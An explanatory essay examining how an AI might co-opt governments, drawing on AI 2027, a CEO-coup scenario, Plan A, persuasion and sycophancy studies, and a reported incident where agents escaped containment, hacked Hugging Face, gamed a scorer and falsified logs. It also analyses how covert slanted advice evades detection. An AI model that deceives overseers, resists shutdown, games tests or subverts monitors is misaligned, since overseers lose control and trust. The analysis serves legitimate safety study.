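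*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a critique of the story, argues that Clippy should have had rivals. If a general AI could find these security flaws, thousands of specialised AIs would already have found them, and somebody would have exploited or repaired them. The critique also argues that cloud companies would ask to meet a customer who wanted to spend millions in cryptocurrency.

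Some of its readers disagreed. One replied that companies find serious flaws and sell them to intelligence agencies, so the flaws go unrepaired. Another suggested that Clippy could hire people to attend the meetings. But a third conceded that it was somewhat implausible for one engineer to train Clippy while nobody else had comparable specialised models, unless regulation had prevented people from building them.

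### Which of the 2022 assumptions have held up

Gwern was right that companies would want general AIs that can act. They now train models to browse the web, write programs and operate computers. He was also right that a model would do better with more computing power to think with while it worked. HQU thinks aloud, much as recent models write out their reasoning. Nobody at MoogleBook reads HQU's thoughts, but OpenAI's researchers have read their models' reasoning and found plans to cheat in it.

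The training data of modern models certainly includes stories like the one that inspires HQU. According to *gwern's Shortform*, almost all large language models have LessWrong in their training data. That makes it easy for a model to imitate an evil AI, but it doesn't mean the model would decide it was one.

Some of the smaller details also look less far-fetched. In 2024, fraudsters used faked colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring about $25 million. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, where Clippy also finds its most important flaw. People set up both of these, and neither comes close to Clippy's takeover of a billion devices.

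Real AI companies built their leading models by training very large networks on text and then rewarding them for completing tasks, whereas HQU evolved from small programs made of basic operations. The companies' training runs involve large teams and can cost more than $100 million, so they are much harder to overlook than one researcher's overnight experiment. HQU also never stops learning, but most language models released through 2025 kept the same weights after training.

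AI abilities have improved quickly since 2022, but over several years and many models rather than in one night. Governments have therefore had much more warning than in Gwern's story, and time to bring AI into officials' everyday work. The only government AI in the story is LevAIthan, which sits in a laboratory and watches for threats. An AI could gain power by advising officials only if they used it much more widely than that.

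## Scenarios in which rival AIs or company leaders seek the power

Gwern's AI takes power from people who hardly know it exists, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* people hand power over. They do so because the leading AI hides its own goals, one company is well ahead of its American rivals, and the United States and China keep racing. The AI Futures Project also explores what might happen if these assumptions were wrong. In those scenarios, power can go to a committee, a chief executive or several competing AIs.

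| Story | What changes | Route into government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending, April 2025 | OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and builds an obedient AI | Company leaders and officials control the AI together | Prosperity, with a small committee in charge |
| The chief executive's coup, October 2025 | The AI is obedient, but secretly to one man | The AI advises everyone in his favour, and a friendly president appoints him | He rules from behind the President |
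| Competing AIs, 2026 | Two American rivals are a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down | Agent-4 offers its help to dozens of governments | The AIs divide up space, and humans get a quarter |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | The United States and China agree to slow down | Governments inspect each other's datacentres | Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and officials still decide everyday policy |

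### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending starts from the same decision in October 2027, but the Oversight Committee acts on the warnings. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down and returns to a less capable model. Outside researchers join the safety team. They switch to a design that reasons in text people can read, which lets them catch bad goals as they develop. Eventually they build a superintelligence that does what the committee wants.

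The government makes up for the lost time by taking computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors and giving it to OpenBrain. With more chips and no domestic rivals, the company can use some of its lead to work on safety. But this also removes the other American companies that could have built an AI to act as a check on OpenBrain's.

Officials depend on AI about as heavily in this ending as in the race ending. Agent-5's advice to them served Agent-4, whereas the new superintelligence gives the committee extremely good advice on achieving the committee's own goals. The committee still chooses those goals, so the AI hasn't co-opted it. Voters and members of Congress may find the difference hard to see, since a few people with a superintelligence now make the important decisions.

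The committee happens to use its power well, but nothing in the arrangement guarantees this. It releases the AI to the public, and a period of rapid growth follows. In the race ending, the committee voted 6–4, so six people could give the superintelligence an order that nobody outside the committee could resist. The team warns that rulers with fully loyal AIs could stay in power while ignoring the law, the public and even their former allies.

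China does worse than the United States. Even in this hopeful ending, its AI, also superintelligent by now, is misaligned and weaker than the American one. The United States offers the Chinese AI resources deep in space in return for its cooperation, and the AI accepts, making its own bargain with China's rival.

### The chief executive's invisible coup

Members of a committee can at least restrain one another. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive acts before the committee exists. Alex Kastner wrote it while on a research programme with the AI Futures Project, which published it on 21 October 2025.

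In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse or warn somebody, but that AIs could do this work instead. In this scenario, the coup depends on an AI with a secret loyalty, which serves its customers normally and passes its developer's tests but advances one person's interests whenever it can do so unnoticed. If it also helps to train later AIs, it can pass the loyalty on, so one person who tampers with one model could end up controlling systems that governments and armies buy years later.

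In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to soon take AI seriously and push him aside. He believes he is the right person to lead humanity into a better future, and he also likes being in control. He can talk privately to an unmonitored version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request. It tells him that it could make all the company's AIs loyal to him if somebody switched off certain monitors and gave it access to the right computers.

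He gives the order in August. Chinese spies have recently been caught at the company, so he pretends to be investigating insiders and asks a few submissive employees for the permissions he lacks. His copies of Agent-3 then corrupt training data and retrain OpenBrain's AIs on it. When Agent-4 appears, it seems to follow the company's rules but really works for him. Few people are in a position to notice, because almost all of this happens inside a company where AIs do most of the research and other AIs do most of the monitoring.

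The President creates the Oversight Committee later that year, and the chief executive loses his special access, but by then this no longer matters. When other committee members consider taking more power for themselves, Agent-4 scares them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge the American AI projects. Suspicious rival executives insist on having their own AIs examine Agent-5, but Agent-5 passes the tests by deception. The executives' complaints then look like envy, which is part of their motive.

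Agent-5 advises nearly every ambitious person in the country, but it gives the chief executive and his allies better advice and sometimes sabotages his rivals. It also adjusts social media to favour him. One of his friends wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. Chinese diplomats start negotiating with him first and meeting the President afterwards as a ceremony. AI Futures Project compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan in the name of a powerless emperor.

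He could probably use weaknesses that Agent-5 has hidden in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons to stage a military coup, but he doesn't need to. Agent-5 stays within the law in the race ending for the same reason. The President keeps his nominal authority in both stories, and the main difference is whether a human or an AI benefits.

The members of the team put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over first. If there were a 40% chance of an AI takeover (a number chosen only for illustration), the overall chance would be between

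0.6 × 2% = 1.2% and 0.6 × 20% = 12%.

Kastner calls his plot one of a few stories that seem about equally likely to him. It requires a company with a commanding lead and a leader who wants power.

This scenario also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they choose, yet nobody can reliably check which goals it has. These assumptions are hard to reconcile. If the chief executive can't inspect Agent-4's goals, he can't be sure that it is loyal to him. An AI that was only using him would behave exactly like a loyal one until it no longer needed him. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would therefore make an AI takeover easier, since the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily bring in other people to supervise it.

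Another reader, commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, doubted that manipulation would achieve so much. The reader guessed that adjusting social media and advice could multiply the odds of success by no more than about ten, which would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only about one in a hundred. Kastner replied that a superintelligence could nudge people all over the internet and tailor each message to the individual, which would be much more powerful than today's disinformation. The objection is a good one against the election, where millions of people have to change their minds, but it is weaker against the rest of the plot, in which Agent-5 also runs the datacentres and writes code for weapons.

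The founders of OpenAI had a similar worry. In an email later released in a lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". AI Futures Project thinks a concerned government could prevent such a coup, and more easily than misalignment. It could require monitoring that no employee, including the chief executive, can switch off, and ban companies from keeping an AI that never refuses. The timing matters because the government in the story does not establish oversight until a few months after the chief executive has corrupted the AIs that its committee will rely on.

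### Rival AIs that bargain with governments

Agent-4 accepts its shutdown quietly in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. Kokotajlo has since admitted that this is a flaw, because Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist. Agent-4 does resist in "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?", which Steven Veld wrote with help from the *AI 2027* team. Veld also gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

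In AI Futures Project's story, competition pushes the companies to release their AIs early, so the public learns sooner what they can do. NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. The company finds that its AI knew about the danger and told nobody. Congress then requires companies to submit their best models for government testing and spends $1.5 billion on safety research. The government is therefore already worried when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October.

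Officials can also consult Elara-3, a mostly honest AI from Elaris, which had kept its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals did. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out anything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous but still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has it shut down.

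This partly answers Kokotajlo's question to Vitalik Buterin about who would supply officials with a second, trustworthy AI. A close competitor could, if it had solved enough of the alignment problem. Veld says he is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. His story also suggests that officials could make the right decision without proof if they still had another AI to use after switching one off.

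Agent-4 prepared for this in September by deciding to let the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. Hackers took a copy in early October, and DeepCent gave it to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly agree to work together. They run so many copies of each other throughout DeepCent that neither can easily betray the other. By the time China also decides to freeze Agent-4, Deep-1 is almost as capable, and Agent-4 has sent copies of itself to computers around the world.

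In November Agent-4 publishes itself online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate the world. It says the leaders need only trust it more than they trust the United States, and that they can run it in their own datacentres, watch what it does and switch it off at any time. It also mentions to leaders who might be tempted that it could help them personally.

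The leaders who accept Agent-4 know that the United States has judged it probably misaligned, whereas officials in Washington believe that Agent-5 is safe. The leaders accept Agent-4 because they fear that countries without powerful AI will be at the mercy of countries that have it.

The American government threatens sanctions and makes a counter-offer. It sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for nations that let American inspectors search their datacentres for Agent-4, and it gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They point out that they would still depend on the United States.

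These governments are cautious at first and give Agent-4 only unimportant tasks. Agent-4 then secretly helps hackers and terrorists so that governments need its help against them. Crime falls wherever governments use it for policing. As international tension grows, several countries let it choose targets for drones and missiles, and it hacks other countries' weapons. In less than two months it has gained more military influence than most advisers could in a career, though no country has lost control of its nuclear weapons.

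In December Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if American AI development continues. Elara-3 advises the White House to respond with restraint. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, had hoped for a larger war, but they put their chance of taking over at 10% and expect the Americans to overtake them soon. They contact Elara-3 directly and offer a deal in which humans keep Earth, Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

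The deal gives Deep-2 and Agent-4, the weaker side, far more than they could expect from fighting. If they had a 10% chance of winning everything and split it two to one, they would get about 6.7% and 3.3% on average. The deal gives them 50% and 25%. In the story, Elara-3 agrees to this because it hates the destruction a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. Still, its opponents were running out of time, so it probably could have offered them much less.

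The White House knows about the bargain and accepts it. China's leaders know only about the public part, a treaty to control AI development that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for a few months. The AIs then build Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and their secret agreement. Later, Elara-3 helps the Americans overthrow the Chinese government, which Deep-2 has betrayed. Veld observes that American decisions improve once officials consult an honest AI, while governments that rely on Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse decisions. Close competition in this story therefore protects some governments but leaves others more exposed.

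Kokotajlo found the sequence of crises and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought Veld expected far too much of the public, arguing that four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for a day before people returned to their usual political quarrels. If the reader is right, the government would have much less reason to shut Agent-4 down at the start of October.

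### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which describes what they think governments should do rather than what they predict will happen (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen said the team wants the change to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

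The team doesn't expect companies to slow down nearly enough by themselves. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian article about the plan, Kokotajlo once asked about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was three months, and the respondents thought the company would give up only one month of that lead for safety.

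Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, describes its central agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By the late 2020s, several alarming advances have convinced the American government that it can't control AI while racing China. The President proposes joint regulation. China agrees because it shares some of these fears, and because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for datacentres that use as much power as a city. The chips then go to licensed datacentres, where each side's inspectors can install equipment that shows what the other is doing, so neither country has to trust the other. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, add that each country would regulate its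 own companies and the others would verify the results, without a global regulator.

Alexander reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, so a cheating government could keep about 1.5%. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous AI needed as much computing as all the world's AI chips now do in a year. A secret project with 1.5% of those chips would need about 67 years. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could achieve every two years, it would need about nine years, and if they did so every year, about five and a half. The team's own estimate is more than a decade, but because algorithms improve, a deal that controlled only chips would not last very long.

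This is one reason the plan doesn't stop AI altogether. Another is that agreements break down, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia eventually did. The two countries therefore raise the permitted level of AI ability together in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human experts. They spend the following years using these AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

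### How Plan A tries to keep officials in control

Plan A's first protection is that nobody builds an AI as capable as Agent-5 until people know how to give it the right goals. The AIs of the 2030s may still be somewhat misaligned, so they work in datacentres whose outside connections are so slow that copying themselves out would take decades. Their reasoning stays readable, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

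In the same team's race ending, the American and Chinese AIs conspire against both governments, which suggests a problem with using AIs as guards. Plan A relies on its AIs being less capable and easier to read than those, and on people constantly testing the security. If an AI came close to escaping, the authorities would be ready to bargain with it as well as fight it.

Officials in Plan A still take a lot of advice from AI. Voters, politicians and journalists use AI forecasters to predict what different policies would do, and the team hopes that trustworthy forecasts will improve politics. This could easily turn into the dependence that Agent-5 exploits. The plan reduces the danger by making the approved AIs available to everyone, so that no single company advises both sides of every argument. Officials would still need to know that the forecasters were honest.

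They would also be governing an economy that changed very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people live on a dividend from the government. Small differences in growth could restart the arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years the United States would have gained on China by a factor of

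(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

Both countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones, where all the parties can inspect the factories. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets its robots from such zones.

Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs share their goals, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy. But if one of them tried to stage a coup or launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI controlling the weapons would refuse.

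Governments would hand over a specific power openly and knowingly, so this would not be co-option as Agent-5 practises it. But they might not be able to take the power back. Officials would keep control of policy only because the AIs let them, so that control would depend on people having judged the AIs correctly in 2040. Replying to a critic in the comments on *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a co-author agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs wise enough for this, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

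### What happens without the deal

The alternatives include Plan S, a long global halt, and Plan C, in which developers have much less time to make their AIs safe. Plan S would avoid relying on imperfect AIs in the 2030s. The main argument against it is that the halt would eventually collapse and the race would resume at full speed, perhaps with better chips. Some readers have replied that governments could destroy many of the chips and the factories that make them, which would give the world more time even if the agreement failed.

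The case for Plan A rests on two main dangers if nobody slows down. The plan's authors put the chance that a misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit, which adds that there is nothing close to a scientific consensus on this. If the AI obeys its makers instead, a handful of people or even one person could control the only superintelligence. *AI 2027*'s endings have the same two outcomes, one with an AI in charge and the other with a very small group in charge.

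### Objections to Plan A

Many of the objections concern politics. Csaba Tóth, commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement, argued that the plan assumes American leaders will come to see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, although most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. He also asked why a frightened government would leave such dangerous technology with private companies, when voters dislike them and the President already has legal powers he could use to take them over. A candidate promising a takeover would have a much simpler message than one promising a verified treaty.

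Nationalisation would change Plan A considerably, because it would give the executive branch direct control of the AIs. The plan keeps several companies in business partly so that power stays divided. *Plan A* acknowledges that American government needs work, and its suggestions for further research include reforms ranging from easier hiring of technical experts to constitutional amendments.

Alexander responds to political doubts by saying that Plan A deliberately portrays America as wise, while other countries still act in their own interests. He sees the plan as a minimum standard, so a politician who rejects it should be able to describe a better destination. He also argues that a government in a crisis will probably use whatever plan is ready. This is a reasonable defence of writing the plan, but it doesn't make the first step any more likely. A commenter in an *AI 2040* discussion on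 the EA Forum doubted that such a strange document would persuade politicians.

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, objected that Plan A decides too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that he seriously misrepresented the plan and that the opposite is true. It rejects the charge of central planning because the plan proposes markets where possible, such as "cap and trade" systems, in which a government limits the total amount of something and companies buy and sell shares of it. The response concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to design this way. It also accepts that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a real disadvantage if one expects them to use the power badly.

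Plan A would put inspectors inside the datacentres, which would reduce the risk of a coup by a chief executive, but it would also give two governments a joint say over the most powerful technology in the world. Officials could misuse that power even without a misaligned AI. The foreign inspectors would offer some protection, since neither government could secretly train an AI in a licensed datacentre. They would be less useful if both governments wanted the same thing, such as better surveillance of their own citizens.

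Other critics question whether verification would work. One reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a discussion by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked what would happen if a secret project found a completely different design that needed far less computing power. A reply pointed out that such leaps have been rare and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. *Additional research for Plan A*, however, acknowledges that its authors disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

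Some critics also think the authors are too confident of a sudden jump in AI ability, and Mowshowitz finds their economic forecasts too optimistic. He argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan could still work with much slower growth. That seems right for the inspections, which don't depend on anyone becoming rich. But slower growth would make the politics harder, because governments would have less to offer people and companies that lost out from the delay.

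## Could an AI gain this much influence over officials?

The scenarios in which an AI co-opts a government depend on four things. Officials have to use the AI for important decisions, and its advice has to change what they decide. The AI also has to pursue an aim of its own while working for many people, and everyone with the power to stop it has to miss this or fail to act. As of October 2026, there is good evidence that officials use AI and that AI can change people's minds. There is some evidence that AI agents can work together against their developer's wishes, but no public evidence that any AI has had a political plan.

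### What officials use AI for

Some senior politicians already consult chatbots. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He might ask what others had done, or whether he should do the complete opposite. His spokesman said he didn't give the chatbots sensitive information. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

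Legislatures and armed forces have adopted AI too. In September 2025, the US House of Representatives announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for thousands of its staff. In October, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close" and that he was using AI to help make decisions as a commander. In December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors.

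Most known uses of AI in government are fairly ordinary. When the British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting and summarising documents. But clerical work can influence a decision. If a department receives 40 objections to a plan and an AI picks out the five it considers most serious, the minister may never hear about the other 35.

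Albania appeared to go further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. But the official decree made Rama himself responsible for it, so he kept the legal power and the AI got only the title, which is the reverse of co-option.

None of these cases comes close to AI 2027, where most senior officials talk to one AI for hours every day. Kristersson used at least two chatbots from competing companies and could have stopped using either. The public record may be misleading, though, because politicians can exaggerate their use of AI to seem modern and armies rarely publish what their classified systems recommend.

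### Whether its advice would change their minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

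The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching program that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
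|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. On a committee split 6–4, persuading two members of the majority to switch sides would reverse the result.

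The AI seems to have won mostly by giving people more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when a persuader told them something false.

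In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. So the AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, though the stakes were very low.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

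Officials should be harder to persuade than these participants, who were talking to a stranger in a paid online survey and had nobody to consult. A minister has staff who know the subject, a party with its own position, and rivals who will attack her if she makes a mistake. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7 points). The researchers also warn that its lead may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a minister's chief of staff.

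But an official who uses an AI every day comes to know and trust it too, and her staff may use the same one. She can also talk to it again before the effect wears off, or vote the same afternoon. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations have a larger effect. An official could reduce the AI's advantage by asking for short briefings and having someone check the facts, but an AI limited in this way still matched coached champions and would cost far less to employ.

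### Deference and flattery

If officials trusted an AI's advice enough to follow it without argument, the AI could influence them without being especially persuasive. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on this kind of trust than on superhuman persuasion. Studies have found mixed results on how readily people defer to AI.

In the study closest to this question, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm, and this was also true of the more than a thousand civil servants who took part. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because Dutch authorities had recently been caught up in a scandal over wrongly accusing families of benefit fraud while using an algorithm. The study compared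 algorithms with human experts, so it doesn't show that officials ignore algorithms. An AI that officials trusted only as much as a human expert could still have a lot of influence, because it could advise all of them at once.

Experience with AI also affects deference. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least AI experience tended slightly to reject its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Many officials who have recently started using chatbots probably belong in the middle group. A 2026 study of moral advice by Landes, Francis and Everett, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, is titled *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

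Language models also tend to flatter their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering AI more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

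Flattery can earn an AI trust that it could use later, and may make officials less willing to listen to a human adviser who disagrees with them. It doesn't by itself give the AI control of a government, because it pushes each official further towards what she already wanted. If two senators disagree, a flattering AI will make both more stubborn. But an AI with its own aim could agree with an official on almost everything and steer her only on the few questions that mattered to that aim.

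Crude flattery is also easy to spot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised almost anything. People would have taken much longer to discover an AI that flattered them only slightly, or only when they asked about AI regulation.

### Whether an AI would pursue one aim across many users

In July 2026, AI agents pursued a shared aim against the wishes of their developer, OpenAI, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

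Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

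The agents behaved in some of the ways that the scenarios require. One coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. They also studied how to change the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they checked.

But the agents had a common aim because they were all taking the same kind of test. An AI that advises one senator on the budget and another on defence gets a different task from each. To steer both towards the same result, it would need a goal that came from its training and persisted across conversations. The incident doesn't show that any AI has such a goal, or suggest that the agents wanted influence over a government. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test.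 A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The case is still relevant to AI 2027, in which Agent-4's desire for power develops from training that rewards success. An agent that will break rules to get a high score might also break them to pursue another goal, if its training gave it one. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations of such cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would be better evidence about co-option than the size of the attack is.

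The agents were also much worse at deception than Agent-5. They went to great lengths to hide their cheating because they thought the scorer would read their records. The scorer did not read them, so much of this effort was wasted. An AI that misjudged a committee this badly might draw attention to itself by answering questions nobody had asked.

### Whether anyone would notice and stop it

An AI that influences a government has to avoid exposure many times. Suppose each improper act has an independent chance *p* of being exposed. The chance that *n* acts all go unnoticed is

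(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that any one act is noticed, is 1%, then 100 acts all go unnoticed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If *p* is 0.1%, they all go unnoticed about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

| Chance of exposure per act | 10 acts unnoticed | 100 acts unnoticed | 1,000 acts unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

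This favours biased but lawful advice over blackmail or forgery. Suppose each act of blackmail has a 1% chance of being exposed, while a piece of slanted advice achieves a tenth as much but has only a 0.01% chance. An AI could then get the same influence from 1,000 pieces of advice as from 100 acts of blackmail, and its chance of escaping notice would be 90% rather than 37%. Exposure would also do the AI less harm, because a one-sided briefing looks like a mistake or an honest difference of opinion, while a blackmail message is proof of wrongdoing.

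The assumption of independence is unrealistic because one discovery would make people check everything else the AI had done, and copies of the same AI would probably use the same methods. A reliable way of reading an AI's goals could expose the whole scheme at once, however careful the AI had been. That is why Agent-5 has to build a fake interpretability tool before it can safely advise anyone.

Someone who compared many pieces of advice could also notice a bias that no individual official could see. Suppose an honest adviser would favour AI companies in half of a set of decisions, while the AI favours them in 55%. Nobody could detect the difference from ten briefings. Over 400, chance would typically shift the share by about 2.5 percentage points, so a five-point gap would be suspicious. An auditor would need access to advice from across the government and a good idea of what an honest adviser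 would have said. She could ask the AI pairs of questions that differed only in the effect on AI companies, although a capable AI might recognise the test.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI misbehaviour can be hard to detect. OpenAI said the behaviour behind it had emerged in May, more than two months earlier, CyberScoop reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Investigators later had so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

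OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged this activity as unsafe. If so, officials who use those products have better protection than the company's own test environment did. But a program designed to detect hacking would not be designed to flag a polite, lawful and slightly misleading policy memo.

### What officials did in a simulated crisis

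Even if somebody raised the alarm, officials would still have to decide what to do. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of exercises on this problem, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Participants in many of them play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. Girven writes in the project's newsletter that the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict what will happen.

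*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Each took two hours and had a different group of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and no one knows what their goals are.

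The participants struggled most to work out whom to blame. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for conflict with China, perhaps over Taiwan. If an AI was acting by itself, they wanted China's help to contain it. They couldn't easily do both. They also thought the United States lacked the means to shut down selected machines, restore critical infrastructure from backups or strike back at the AI. They wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, but many pointed out that most of the experts work for AI companies. The government would also have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information.

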